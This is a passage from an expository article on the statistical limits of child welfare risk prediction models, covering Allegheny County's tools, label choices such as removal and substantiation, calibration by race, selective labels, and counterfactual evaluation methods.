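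A wider duty to report can also cause errors that the odds formula cannot correct. New reporters may report less serious cases, which changes the mix of families. The removal model also uses the number of earlier reports as a predictor, and after 2014 the same family could be reported more often without any change in its circumstances. This could alter the ranking as well as the probabilities. The only sure remedy is to compare predictions with recent outcomes, but the label covers two years, so the county could not fully observe the outcomes of reports made in early 2015 until early 2017.

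Changes in the county's own databases can cause similar problems. Vaithianathan and colleagues left public benefit records out of the second version because those records no longer matched the data used for the first. They also dropped most of the behavioral health predictors because diagnosis definitions had changed and they could not reconcile the old categories with the new ones.

### Too few removals to be sure

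Rarity also leaves analysts with few events to learn from. King and Zeng showed that ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of a rare event in small samples, the opposite of the error caused by rebalancing. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Paul Allison (2012) attributes the problem to the small number of events rather than their rarity. At the same 2% event rate, he considers 20 events among 1,000 cases a problem, while 200 among 10,000 may be enough and 2,000 among 100,000 are plenty.

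By that standard, Hello Baby has enough removals. At the overall rate, its training set of 39,365 births would include about 714 removals. It would include only about 70 deaths and near-deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment, which is much closer to Allison's problem case.

Checking calibration also requires enough events, and the test set is smaller than the training set. Hello Baby's top 5% contains about 658 test births, and the county removed 19.9% of those children. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 17% to 23%, so a prediction at either end would be hard to rule out. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because Vaithianathan and colleagues kept siblings together in either the training or the test set. Siblings tend to share the same outcome, so these births provide less information than 658 unrelated ones would.

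The relative uncertainty grows quickly as the outcome gets rarer. If 13 of the 658 children had a more serious outcome, the observed rate would be 2%, with an interval of about 1.2% to 3.4%. An analyst could not tell whether a prediction of 2% was right or off by half.

### What a score from 1 to 20 leaves out

Ventile scores don't show how far apart children's predicted risks are. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that two cases that both score 19 may differ more in absolute risk than one scoring 6 and one scoring 10. Each score holds 5% of the cases. Most predictions are low and close together, so a lower score usually covers a narrow range of risk, but the highest scores cover a wide range because predictions near the top are more spread out. With invented figures, scores of 6 and 10 might mean risks of 4% and 7%, while the cases scoring 19 range from 30% to 40%.

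A screener therefore cannot tell whether a child scoring 19 only just reached that score or nearly reached 20. The scale also does not show how common the outcome is. The top 5% had a removal rate of about 20% in Hello Baby and about 55% in the second hotline tool, but both groups would score 20. Chouldechova and colleagues say that the choice of a 1-to-20 scale "was not a principled decision" and that the team was reconsidering it, but the second version kept the scale.

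Removal rates also depend on whether they count children or reports. Within two years, the county removed 13% of the children it had initially screened in between April 2010 and May 2016. In the test data for the second version, about 21% of reports counted as removals. This rate is probably higher partly because a report counts as a removal if the county removes any child named in it. A probability that is right for one child will usually be too low for a report that names several.

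### The first tool's overstated accuracy

The published accuracy of the first hotline tool was too high for two reasons, which Chouldechova and colleagues disclosed in 2018.

First, the developers picked 30% of the child records at random for testing, which split some siblings between the training and test sets. The county often removes siblings together, so a model that had fitted a family's circumstances in training would look accurate when tested on a sibling. Chouldechova and colleagues call this the main cause of the overstatement. They add that some children appeared in both sets through different reports. Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no child appeared in both. The two accounts share several authors, but neither explains the difference.

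Second, the developers chose the model's 71 predictors using all the data, before they separated out the test cases. A predictor that fit the test cases by chance was therefore more likely to get into the model.

The original report gave AUCs of 0.769 to 0.783. To estimate the true figure, Chouldechova and colleagues built a copy of the model, choosing predictors from the training data alone and keeping any child or report from appearing in both the training and test sets. The copy had an AUC of 0.74. Flagging the 25% of cases that the copy scored highest would have caught 54% of removals, with a false positive rate of 20%. The model in use had not changed, and the team said that finding the errors earlier would not have affected the decision to use it.

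XGBoost performed best in the same corrected test, with an AUC of 0.80. In the test for the second version, its AUC was 0.758. That test used fewer predictors and split the records differently, so it is hard to tell which change lowered the AUC. One model's lead of a few hundredths over another may not hold in a new test.

### Removal rates for Black and White children with the same score

Chouldechova and colleagues checked the copy of the first model for calibration by race on the corrected test set of 14,417 investigated records. Among children who scored 20, the county removed 50% of the Black children and 30% of the White children. A White child who scored 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child who scored 18. Calibration was also poor at a score of 19 and at scores of 1 to 5. A random forest model had a similar problem at high scores but much smaller gaps at low ones.

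Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 percentage points. One score covers about 720 of the test records. If 300 of them were for Black children and 300 for White children, each rate would have a margin of error of 5 to 6 points.

The second version reduced the problem, or at least its developers measured it differently. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that non-Black children still scored slightly too high relative to Black children. But they concluded that the model was not miscalibrated by race in the sense that a high-risk flag went with a similar increase in the risk of removal for both groups, 3.1-fold for Black children and 3.2-fold for non-Black children.

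Similar ratios for the two groups do not show that the predictions are calibrated. Suppose the county removed 50% of flagged Black children and 16% of unflagged Black children, but 30% of flagged non-Black children and 9.4% of unflagged non-Black children. The ratios would again be about 3.1 and 3.2, but a flag would mean a 50% risk of removal for a Black child and a 30% risk for a non-Black child.

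Developers can fix such a gap by recalibrating the scores separately for each group, which Chouldechova and colleagues said they might do. This would not equalize the groups' error rates. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might give every child a risk of either 50% or 10%, and an agency might flag only the children given 50%. The false positive rate would then be 36% in a group where half the children are given 50%, and 12% in a group where a fifth are. When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect model cannot in general be calibrated for each group and also have equal error rates.

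### Calibrated to removals, not to harm

All of these checks compare predictions with removals. Suppose a model gives 1,000 children a 10% risk and the county removes 100 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated to removals whether 50 of the 1,000 children suffered serious maltreatment or 200 did. Removal is a proxy for maltreatment, so the recorded rate may be higher or lower than the rate of harm. Recalibration cannot correct this label error because it adjusts the predictions to fit the same records.

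The racial gap at a score of 20 may mean that the score understated the danger to Black children, in which case recalibration would direct more attention to children who needed it. But the county may instead have removed Black children more readily than White children who faced the same danger. Recalibration would then raise Black children's scores to match those decisions, so the scores would predict removals more accurately but harm less accurately.

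## Recorded outcomes as stand-ins for maltreatment

Child welfare databases offer three main labels: another report about the child, a substantiated allegation, and a removal from home. The choice of label affects the base rate, because substantiation and removal are much rarer than contact with the agency. In fiscal 2024, according to Child Welfare Monitor, US agencies investigated or assessed 40.6 of every 1,000 children and confirmed maltreatment for 7.2. About 2.3 per 1,000 entered foster care, based on 170,955 entries and the child population implied by the federal rates.

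### Repeat reports

A repeat report shows that someone was worried enough to contact the hotline again. It is common and doesn't depend on an investigator's finding or a judge's order. In the year ending June 2024, Missouri's hotline took reports about 71,202 children, and 14,186 of them (20%) were reported more than once, according to the Missouri Department of Social Services' *Child Abuse and Neglect Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024*. A two-year window like Allegheny County's would give a higher share, because a child first reported in June had only weeks to be reported again within Missouri's one-year count.

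This label misses harm that nobody outside the family notices. In Missouri, three-quarters of reporters were people legally required to report, such as teachers, nurses and police officers. Harm to a toddler who sees few of these people has fewer chances of being reported.

Repeat reports also occur without serious harm, for example when separated parents in a custody dispute accuse each other or several people call about the same minor problem. The number of referrals also depends on reporting rules. Texas and Arkansas banned anonymous reports shortly before fiscal 2024, and referrals then fell by 6% in Texas and 10% in Arkansas. Vermont had 169.1 referrals per 1,000 children and Hawaii had 19.2, partly because Vermont's hotline also handles truancy and juvenile delinquency.

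### Substantiation and what counts as neglect

Substantiation is the closest of the recorded outcomes to a finding about what happened to the child, because an investigator has weighed the evidence. But the evidence is often poor, since infants cannot describe what happened, and adults and older children do not always tell the truth. Missouri has a separate category for cases in which the evidence falls short but the caseworker sees signs that could lead to abuse or neglect. This category covered 2.4% of reported children in fiscal 2024. A model trained on substantiation would count these children as not maltreated.

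Child Welfare Monitor cites research suggesting that substantiation decisions are inaccurate, and that a report alone predicts later reports and developmental problems almost as well as a substantiated report. This could mean that investigators learn little about a child's future. Services after substantiation could also reduce later risk, which would make children with substantiated and unsubstantiated reports look more alike than they were when they were investigated.

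Most findings are of neglect. In fiscal 2023, neglect was the only type of maltreatment in 64.1% of confirmed cases, and physical abuse was the only type in 10.6%, according to CWLA, the Child Welfare League of America. Missouri's caseworkers also record what they found in more detail. Among the 2,332 children with substantiated neglect:

| Caseworker's finding | Children | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of supervision | 1,722 | 74% |
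| Shelter that was unsafe or inadequate | 438 | 19% |
| Failure to protect the child | 309 | 13% |
| Unsanitary conditions at home | 267 | 11% |

One child can have several findings, and the same finding can cover different situations. "Lack of supervision" could describe a toddler alone beside a pool or a ten-year-old alone for an evening, and inadequate shelter may reflect a family's poverty. Physical abuse also varies in severity: caseworkers recorded bruises, welts or red marks for 782 of the 1,252 physically abused children and fractures for 62.

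A finding of neglect can therefore be correct even when the child was not seriously maltreated. Developers cannot solve this by excluding neglect, because some neglect is extremely dangerous. Neglect was a factor in 38 of the 55 deaths that Missouri attributed to abuse or neglect that year.

What counts as neglect also changes over time. Finkelhor and colleagues report that since 1993, substantiated sexual abuse has fallen by 70% and physical abuse by 63%, but neglect by only 31%. They suggest that agencies may have begun to identify newer forms of neglect, such as drug-affected babies and children exposed to domestic violence, and that this may have hidden a decline in the older forms.

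### Removal

The removal label records a judge's order, so it misses every child who suffers serious harm but stays at home, including when the violent adult moves out or the agency provides services instead.

Children also enter care for reasons other than maltreatment, such as a parent's death or imprisonment. Soneson, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Administrative Data to Better Understand and Address Child Maltreatment*, reviewed 121 studies that linked records from different sources. They classed out-of-home care as a "downstream intervention" rather than a manifestation of maltreatment, and they included studies of it only if the placement resulted directly from maltreatment.

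As Allegheny's two models show, removal is rare among newborns but fairly common among children under investigation.

### How policy changes the recorded rate

Missouri's figures show how much a label's prevalence depends on an agency's procedures. The table compares them with the national figures in the federal *Child Maltreatment 2024* report. The state counts come partly from CWLA's *Missouri's Children* (2026) and partly from the state's own report, which covers a slightly different year. The third row and the foster care rates are calculated from the published figures.

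| | Missouri | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed victims per 1,000 children | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| Confirmed victims as a share of children investigated or assessed | 4.9% | 15.8% |
| Confirmed victims as a share of those with a finding either way | 14% | 22% |
| Children assessed without any finding | 60.6% | 13.9% |
| Foster care entries per 1,000 children | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Missouri sends reports of possible crimes to investigators and most others to family assessments, its form of alternative response. Assessments covered 55,553 children in fiscal 2024. The agency recorded that it had addressed concerns for 62% of them and found no concerns for 25%. Leaving the assessed children out of the calculation raises Missouri's substantiation rate from about one-third of the national rate to about two-thirds. If investigators had handled these children's cases and confirmed maltreatment for one in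 ten, the state's count of victims would have more than doubled.

The same policy probably changes which kinds of maltreatment the label represents. Neglect makes up 40.8% of the maltreatment types recorded for victims in Missouri, compared with 65.4% nationally. Sexual abuse makes up 21.8% in Missouri, compared with 7.7% nationally. A model trained on Missouri's findings would learn to predict a different mix of events than one trained on national findings.

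Missouri's maltreatment rate seems to be less than half the national rate when measured by substantiation, but about one and a half times the national rate when measured by removal. The state had more foster care entries (4,839) than confirmed victims (4,545), which means many of the children it removed cannot have been confirmed victims that year.

Other states differ even more. In 2024, New Jersey confirmed 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine confirmed 15.4. According to USAFacts' *How many children experience abuse or neglect in the US?*, the 2023 rate was 1.7 in Pennsylvania and 16.2 in Massachusetts. Pennsylvania's rate is low partly because the state leaves its general protective services reports out of the federal data. Finkelhor and colleagues warn against comparing state rates directly, because states define and investigate abuse differently.

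A state can also change its rate of confirmed maltreatment by changing its definitions or standard of proof. Texas narrowed its definition of neglect to require "blatant disregard" for the consequences, along with actual harm or immediate danger. New York replaced its standard of "some credible evidence" with a preponderance of the evidence. Both states cite these changes to explain why they confirmed fewer victims. Child Welfare Monitor questions whether the changes fully explain the decline, because the national share of unsubstantiated cases barely moved between 2018 and 2024. However, the national share could easily stay nearly flat even if the shares in two states changed.

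The share of referrals that agencies screened in also fell, from 57.6% in 2017 to 47.1% in 2024. When the federal government released its 2023 figures, ACF said that states attributed the fall in agency responses to better screening tools, cleared backlogs and alternative response programs. A model trained on findings from 2017 could therefore overestimate the rate of findings in 2024 even if maltreatment was just as common in both years.

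### Recorded rates and self-report surveys

Surveys that ask people about maltreatment find far more of it than agencies do. Soneson and colleagues cite surveys finding that 4–16% of children in high-income countries experience physical abuse each year, 10% psychological abuse and 1–15% neglect. Exposure to violence between partners affects 10–20%, and many children experience more than one type of maltreatment.

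Agencies confirmed maltreatment of any type for 0.72% of US children. Even the lowest survey estimate for physical abuse alone is more than five times that share. Physical abuse makes up 15.7% of the maltreatment types recorded for US victims, or roughly 1.1 cases per 1,000 children, so the survey estimates of physical abuse are about 35 to 140 times the recorded rate.

Agencies do not necessarily miss 97% or more of serious physical abuse. Surveys include acts that many agencies would not investigate, and their wide ranges suggest that they use different definitions. A fracture is also more likely than a slap to reach a doctor or teacher who must report it. Still, the surveys show that the absence of a record is weak evidence that a child is safe. Soneson and colleagues add that official data especially under-record less visible types of maltreatment.

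### The arithmetic of label error

Two rates describe how well a label represents serious maltreatment. Label sensitivity, s, is the share of seriously maltreated children who get the record. Label specificity, c, is the share of other children who do not get it, so 1 − c is the rate of false records. If P is the true rate of serious maltreatment in a group, then:

recorded rate = P × s + (1 − P) × (1 − c)

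Suppose 5% of children are maltreated, the agency detects 30% of those cases, and 1% of the other children get a false record. Correct records then cover 1.5% of all children (5% × 30%) and false records cover 0.95% (95% × 1%). The recorded rate is 2.45%, about half the true rate, and only 61% of the records are correct. False records make up the other 39% because the 1% false record rate applies to 19 times as many children as the detection rate does.

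The same formula shows how precision changes when analysts measure it against records. In the table below, which uses invented figures, a flagged group's recorded rate is its apparent precision, and its true rate is its real precision.

| Group | True rate | Detection (s) | False records (1 − c) | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 5% | 30% | 1% | 2.45% |
| Flagged, with ordinary detection | 40% | 30% | 1% | 12.6% |
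| Flagged, with close attention | 40% | 80% | 1% | 32.6% |
| Flagged, with close attention and more false records | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |

With ordinary detection, a flag that is right 40% of the time appears to be right only 12.6% of the time. If agencies watch flagged families closely enough to detect 80% of cases, apparent precision rises to 32.6%, although the children are no more likely to suffer harm. In the last row, apparent precision exceeds true precision, as it does whenever false records outnumber missed cases. The second and fourth rows have nearly the same recorded rate, but serious maltreatment is four times as common in one as in the other.

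Label error can also make a flag seem better or worse at separating high-risk children from the rest. Suppose the flag covers 5% of children and has a true precision of 40%. The true rate among unflagged children is then 3.2%, so flagged children are about 13 times as likely to suffer serious maltreatment. With ordinary detection, their recorded rate is 6.6 times that of unflagged children. If the agency watches only the flagged families closely, the recorded ratio is 17. Error that differs between groups in this way can change who appears to be at highest risk.

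Errors in the records can lower the measured AUC even when they are unrelated to the score. Based on the figures for all children, if a random child with a record is paired with a random child without one, there is about a 59% chance that only the child with the record suffered serious maltreatment. There is about a 40% chance that both or neither did, in which case the model is equally likely to score either child higher. In the remaining 1% of pairs, only the child without the record did. A model with a true AUC of 0.90 would therefore have a measured AUC of about 0.73.

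### Working back from records to the true rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

P = [recorded rate − (1 − c)] ÷ (s + c − 1)

In the first example, this is (2.45% − 1%) ÷ 0.29, which gives the original 5%. The calculation works only if s + c is greater than 1, which means seriously maltreated children are more likely than others to get the record.

Analysts also need to know s and c, which they cannot learn from the label alone. They need a sample of children, including children with no agency record, for whom researchers have independently established what happened. The sample must also resemble the group being studied, since a detection rate for all children may be wrong for families an agency already watches.

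When an outcome is rare, a small error in the assumed rate of false records can make the estimate of its true rate badly wrong. If an analyst assumed a false record rate of 2% instead of 1%, the estimated true rate would fall from 5% to 1.6%. At 2.5%, the estimate would be below zero.

In a high-risk group, the estimated true rate depends more on the assumed detection rate than on the assumed false record rate. With a false record rate of 1%, a recorded rate of 12.6% implies a true rate of 40% if the agency detects 30% of cases, but about 15% if it detects 80%. Raising the false record rate to 2% would lower the 40% estimate only to 38%.

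Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that true maltreatment rates are very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to determine. Without those rates, analysts cannot use this formula to correct Allegheny's apparent precision, but they can try a range of plausible values to see how far off that figure might be.

### Why Allegheny dropped the repeat-report model

The first version of Allegheny's hotline tool showed the screener the highest score that any child on the report received from either the removal model or the repeat-report model. In an example from Vaithianathan and colleagues, the removal model gives two siblings scores of 12 and 7, and the repeat-report model gives them 15 and 11. The screener would see 15, although the highest removal score was 12.

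The developers gave several reasons for using only removal in the second version:

- High scores for repeat reports could reflect custody disputes or frequent calls about a single issue. In its 2024 paper, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services likewise said that high scores could reflect "outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect".
- The initial report was the most racially disproportionate step in the county's process, so a model that predicted reports tended to overrepresent Black children.
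- Screening staff were less likely to see the high-scoring calls as suitable for investigation.
- When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the repeat-report model added nothing beyond the removal model.

The injury comparison is the strongest of these reasons because it uses an outcome recorded outside the child welfare system. But much neglect never causes an injury that a hospital treats, so the repeat-report model could have identified neglected children whom the removal model missed and still matched injuries no better. The staff's reaction is weaker evidence, since the county introduced the tool partly because screeners' judgments were inconsistent.

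The removal model still uses earlier reports as predictors, and they may be useful even though a later report is a poor sign of serious harm. But the change left the county without a model trained on the children it screens out, for whom it has no investigation findings.

### The court's role in the removal label

The county describes its model as predicting safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The main argument for using removal as the label is that a judge's order indicates a serious problem. A caller can make a report with little evidence, and an agency can substantiate an allegation itself, but removal requires a decision by someone outside the agency. Removal also has serious consequences for the family, so a judge is unlikely to order it over a minor concern.

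In the error model, court review mainly reduces false records. Suppose the records in the first example went before a judge who upheld half of the correct ones and a fifth of the false ones. About 80% of the remaining records would be correct, up from 61%, but they would cover only 15% of seriously maltreated children, down from 30%. The judge cannot add cases that the agency never brought to court.

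Critics doubt that any recorded outcome measures maltreatment. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) argues that agencies define maltreatment poorly and inconsistently, and that developers can only train models to predict proxies for it. The paper also notes that a family can become stable or unstable several times, which makes it hard to say when an intervention has succeeded.

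Their study also shows how closely a court can depend on an agency. At the child welfare agency they studied in the US Midwest, caseworkers use their own notes and risk assessments as evidence when they recommend to the court whether a child should return home. A judge who follows their recommendation is partly endorsing the agency's own view.

Moon and colleagues tested whether those risk assessments could predict which children would return to their parents. The best model that used only assessment scores was right in 86.4% of cases, but it identified just 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not return. If the assessments measured danger well and the courts responded mainly to danger, the model should have done better, but the result does not show which of these assumptions is wrong. The data for that model included only 145 families, and the study covered families already receiving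 services rather than families newly reported to a hotline.

Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed Allegheny's model, accept part of the criticism. They called it a valid concern that a model trained on removals may predict the "system response rather than the true underlying risk of adverse events". FREOPP, an advocate of predictive risk models, blurs this distinction in its *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, which says developers usually choose outcomes that are common enough to measure reliably and serve as markers of "future child harm or system involvement". The distinction matters because a family likely to face removal for reasons other than danger may need protection from unnecessary intervention rather than the urgent attention that likely harm may require.

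## Outcomes that depend on the agency's own decisions

An agency's records about a family depend partly on the agency's own actions. If a screener closes a report, no investigator looks for the danger that might lead to a removal. If the agency provides services that work, they prevent a removal that would otherwise have happened. Once scores influence which reports an agency investigates, they also influence the records that developers use to train the next model.

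The label errors in this section result from the agency's own decisions, unlike the ordinary errors covered in the previous section, which can happen whatever the agency does. A model can therefore reproduce those decisions and still do well when analysts test it against the agency's records.

### Reports that nobody investigated

Most of the 8,170 young people in out-of-home care in Kentucky in June 2024 had entered it after an investigation (Kentucky Legislative Research Commission, 2024). The agency is therefore unlikely to remove a child after a screener closes a report, unless a new report or some other event brings the agency back to the family.

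Selective labels exist only for cases on which someone earlier decided to act. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Allegheny County screened out 52% of reports between April 2010 and May 2016, before it had a scoring tool. Within two years, the county received new reports about 53% of the children it had screened out, but nobody knows how many it would have removed if it had investigated the first report.

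Developers can count these children as "not removed" or leave them out. For the second version of the hotline tool, the developers left them out, which excluded 36,410 of the 82,211 records, or 44%.

Both choices can give the wrong risk. Suppose 1,000 reports look identical in the county's databases. The county investigates the 500 that sound worse on the phone and removes 100 children. If it had investigated the other 500, it would have removed 25.

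| Treatment of the 500 closed reports | Estimated risk of removal |
|---|---|
| Count them as "not removed" | 10% |
| Leave them out | 20% |
| Investigate them all | 12.5% |

Leaving out closed reports overstates the risk when screeners pick up on real danger that the databases do not show. This could easily happen in Allegheny County because, as Chouldechova and colleagues explain, screeners there rely largely on the content of the allegation, which the tool does not use.

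The overstatement is probably larger for the kinds of report that screeners usually close, since the few they investigate are likely to be unusually worrying. Families in those reports could then score too high compared with families whom the county nearly always investigates, whereas an equal overstatement for all families would not change the ranking. This error would not show up in the published AUC, because the developers tested the model only on investigated reports.

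Hello Baby partly avoids this problem because the county can check whether it removed each child born there, even if no one made a report. However, the developers left children who died out of the training data, because the county could no longer remove them. Counting these children as "not removed" would have trained the model to rate families like theirs as safe. Leaving them out avoids that error, but the model is then not trained on the families in which a child was killed. Deaths are so rare that this choice barely changes the average predicted risk. It could matter more for the few families whose circumstances resemble those that lead to deaths but not those that lead to removals.

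### Screened-out reports in Kentucky

Kentucky received 91,234 referrals in 2024 and screened in 44,353 of them, according to CWLA's *Kentucky 2026* (2026). It therefore closed 51% without a response from child protective services.

The share of reports screened out can be much higher locally. In Jefferson County, which includes Louisville, the state screened out 14,584 of 19,372 reports in fiscal 2024, or 75%, according to Kentucky Youth Advocates' *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (2025). It later substantiated 15% of the reports it accepted, or about 720. If it had also investigated the screened-out reports and substantiated the same share, it would have substantiated about 2,190 more.

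The true number is probably much lower, because many closed reports fall outside the agency's remit. Kentucky screens out a report if the caller does not allege abuse or neglect, if the alleged victim is over 18, or if the alleged perpetrator is not a parent or caregiver. But the true number cannot be calculated from the state's records.

Ladd (2026) reports in *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* that dozens of Kentucky children with earlier screened-out reports die or nearly die each year. If there were 50 such children a year, that would be about one for every 940 reports the state screened out in 2024. This is only a rough guide to the risk, since one report can name several children and some of the earlier reports may be years old. These cases also don't show that investigations would have prevented the harm. To determine that, analysts would need to know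 how often similar children die after the state does investigate.

Allegheny County found a similar pattern when it reviewed critical incidents. In many of them, screeners had closed several earlier calls about the same child. Chouldechova and colleagues write that each decision was defensible on its own, but that the full history showed the agency should have become involved.

In December 2025, a Kentucky legislative committee asked its staff to describe how the state screens reports. The result was the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted on October 8, 2026. It covers three common critiques of the process:

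- The screening criteria are narrower than state law.
- The agency does not link repeated reports.
- Screening for neglect does not distinguish it from poverty.

Each of these problems would also affect a model trained on Kentucky's records. If the criteria are too narrow, some conduct that the law treats as maltreatment never leads to an investigation, so it never gets a label. If the agency fails to link repeated reports, a family with five reports may look like five families with one each. That would make the number of prior reports, a common predictor, less useful and make repeat reports look rarer than they are. If screeners confuse poverty with neglect, investigators will visit more poor families, and those families will have more chances to receive a label.

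### Outcomes that services prevent

Even when every child has a label, the label may reflect the help the family received. Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes. Each family would have one outcome, Y(0), if the agency did not act and another, Y(1), if it did. The agency can record only one of them.

Suppose an agency knows two types of family, with 1,000 of each. It has served every type A family and no type B family.

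| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without services | 30% | 20% |
| Share of families served | 100% | 0% |
| Risk with services | 10% | About 7% |
| Rate in the agency's records | 10% | 20% |

A model trained on these records predicts a 10% risk for type A and a 20% risk for type B, although type A is in more danger without help. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated to the records, and its AUC on them is 0.60. A model that correctly ranked the families by their risk without services would have an AUC of only 0.40, so an analyst who compared the two by AUC would choose the model with the wrong ranking.

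If the agency acted on the wrong ranking and moved its services from type A to type B, the number of families with the bad outcome would rise from 300 to about 367. The number would rise from 100 to 300 among type A families and fall from 200 to about 67 among type B families. Type A would then appear riskier in the next set of records, and an agency following a model retrained on those records would move its services back to type A.

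The recorded rate is still useful for some purposes. A county estimating how many foster homes it will need next year should predict removals under its current practice. But a screener deciding whether to close a report needs to know what will happen if nobody visits the family.

Allegheny's removal model instead estimates how likely removal is if the county investigates. Some of the investigated families also received services. If those services prevented removals, the model will score similar families too low, as happened with type A.

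### How scores affect the next set of labels

Suppose the county would remove 10% of children in each of two neighborhoods if it investigated every report. It investigates 60% of reports in the first neighborhood and 30% in the second. If developers count reports closed without investigation as "not removed", the recorded rates are 6% and 3%. The county responds by investigating 80% of reports in the first neighborhood and 10% in the second, and the recorded rates become 8% and 1%. The first neighborhood's recorded rate has gone from two times the second's to eight times, although the families have not changed.

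Training only on investigated reports would break this loop, since the rate among them is 10% in both neighborhoods. Allegheny's developers chose to train this way, which has this advantage provided that screeners are equally selective in both places.

The county also limited feedback by predicting removal. Call screeners do not decide whether to remove a child, so a high score cannot lead them to produce the outcome directly, and investigators do not see the score. Chouldechova and colleagues worried that if the tool predicted substantiation, for example, workers might substantiate cases because of their high scores.

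Some feedback can still occur through the predictors, because the model uses a family's history with the agency and an investigation adds findings to that history. A high score can therefore lead to an investigation that raises the family's next score, even if the investigator finds little.

The second version's training data is free of such effects because it ends the month before the county began using the first version. Any model trained on later reports uses records that the tool influenced.

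Acting on a model's predictions can make the model look better or worse than it is. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* that doctors have long worried about self-fulfilling predictions after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect a patient not to recover and withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction seems correct. In child welfare, a high score could similarly lead an agency to find problems that it would have missed in a family with a lower score. But if the score leads to effective help, the bad outcome never happens and the warning looks like a false alarm.

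Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that adding a model to an intake process changes the program itself. They say agencies should judge the model by its effects on decisions and outcomes, as well as by its accuracy on old records.

### Estimating risk without an investigation

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) developed a way to estimate the risk a family would face if the agency did nothing, and to test those estimates. They applied it to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny's hotline, each with over 1,000 predictors.

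The model predicted whether the county would receive another report within six months, which the county can observe whether or not it investigated the first report. Removal could not be the outcome, because the county observes it only for families it investigates.

Their approach has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on all the calls, as a comparison.
2. Train a second model only on calls that the county screened out. This model estimates the risk of a new report if the county does not investigate.
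3. Train a third model to estimate how likely the county was to screen out each call.
4. Combine the second and third models to estimate how accurate any risk score would be if the county had screened out every call.

In symbols, with X for the recorded facts about a call, the second step relies on:

average Y(0) given X = average recorded outcome given X, among screened-out calls

This is true only under certain assumptions. One is that the county had no unrecorded reasons for its decision, so that among calls with the same recorded facts, those it screened out have the same risk without an investigation as those it screened in. The county's data cannot confirm this. Coston and colleagues thought it might be reasonable because their predictors included the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger. It would be much less plausible with only the predictors in Allegheny's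 deployed tool, which leave out the allegation.

Another assumption is overlap, which means that every kind of call must have some chance of being screened out. Overlap fails for calls that a rule requires the agency to investigate. It probably held for many of Allegheny's high-scoring calls, since supervisors overrode nearly one in four of the tool's "mandatory" investigations.

The method also assumes that the decision about one family does not affect another family's outcome. Coston and colleagues considered this reasonable for investigations.

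The two types of family show why these assumptions matter. The agency served every type A family, so there is no overlap, and no method could learn from its records that type A families have a 30% risk without services. If the agency had left a random 100 of the 1,000 unserved, about 30 of them would have had the bad outcome. A model trained on unserved families would then rank type A as riskier than type B, while an ordinary model would still give type A a risk of only 12%. But if caseworkers had instead left the 100 safest-seeming families unserved, and their risk was 15%, type A would again look safer than type B, even to the model trained on unserved families. This is because the records would not show why the caseworkers chose those families.

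### Testing a model of outcomes that did not happen

Testing a model is difficult for the same reason as training one. No one can observe what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, and screened-out families are a poor substitute. Coston and colleagues note that calls about people with a history of abuse are more likely to lead to an investigation, and that the county has more information with which to rank those calls.

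One solution is to give more weight to screened-out calls of a kind that the county usually investigates. If it screens out only 25% of such calls, each one counts four times. Coston and colleagues combined this weighting with the predictions of their second model. For each screened-out call, the estimate is:

estimated outcome = predicted risk + (recorded outcome − predicted risk) ÷ chance of being screened out

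For a call that the county investigated, the estimate is simply the predicted risk.

Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk for each of 1,000 similar calls, and the county screens out 250 of them. Suppose also that the true risk for all 1,000 without an investigation is 50%.

| Calls | Number | Estimate for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 750 | 0.4 | 300 |
| Screened out, with a new report | 125 | 2.8 | 350 |
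| Screened out, with no new report | 125 | −1.2 | −150 |
| All calls | 1,000 | 0.5 on average | 500 |

The individual estimates make no sense as probabilities, but their average is the true 50% because the screened-out calls correct the model's error. This kind of estimate is called doubly robust because it works if either the model of risk or the model of screening decisions is right. Averaging it over flagged calls gives the precision of the flag, and averaging it over calls with similar scores shows whether those scores are calibrated. It still requires the assumptions about unrecorded reasons and overlap.

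Coston and colleagues first tried the method on 100,000 simulated cases for which they knew both potential outcomes. The bad outcome occurred in 40% of cases without treatment and 4% with treatment, and it was recorded in 17%. Testing against the recorded outcomes favored the ordinary model, although the model of untreated risk was better. The doubly robust test came closest to the true results.

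### Results from Allegheny's hotline

The tests disagreed in the same way on the county's data. The ordinary model looked better against recorded outcomes, and the two models looked equally good on screened-out calls alone. The model of risk without an investigation did better on the doubly robust test, which also showed that the ordinary model underestimated that risk.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues compared predicted risks with social workers' decisions. If social workers judge risk reasonably well, children they placed in care should have the highest predicted risks, and screened-out children the lowest. The model of risk without an investigation followed this order, but the ordinary model gave high risks most often to screened-out children.

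They also checked whether each model, trained to predict new reports, could identify investigated children who later entered out-of-home care. The ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, while the other had an AUC of 0.62. If the county investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, the ordinary model would identify just over half of the children who were later placed, and the other model would identify 73%.

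This is fairly strong evidence that the ordinary model had a serious flaw, but weaker evidence that the alternative estimates danger well. The comparison with social workers' decisions is a good test only if those decisions were sound, and an AUC of 0.62 for placement is modest. Allegheny's second version, which predicts placement directly, reached 0.76 in a different test.

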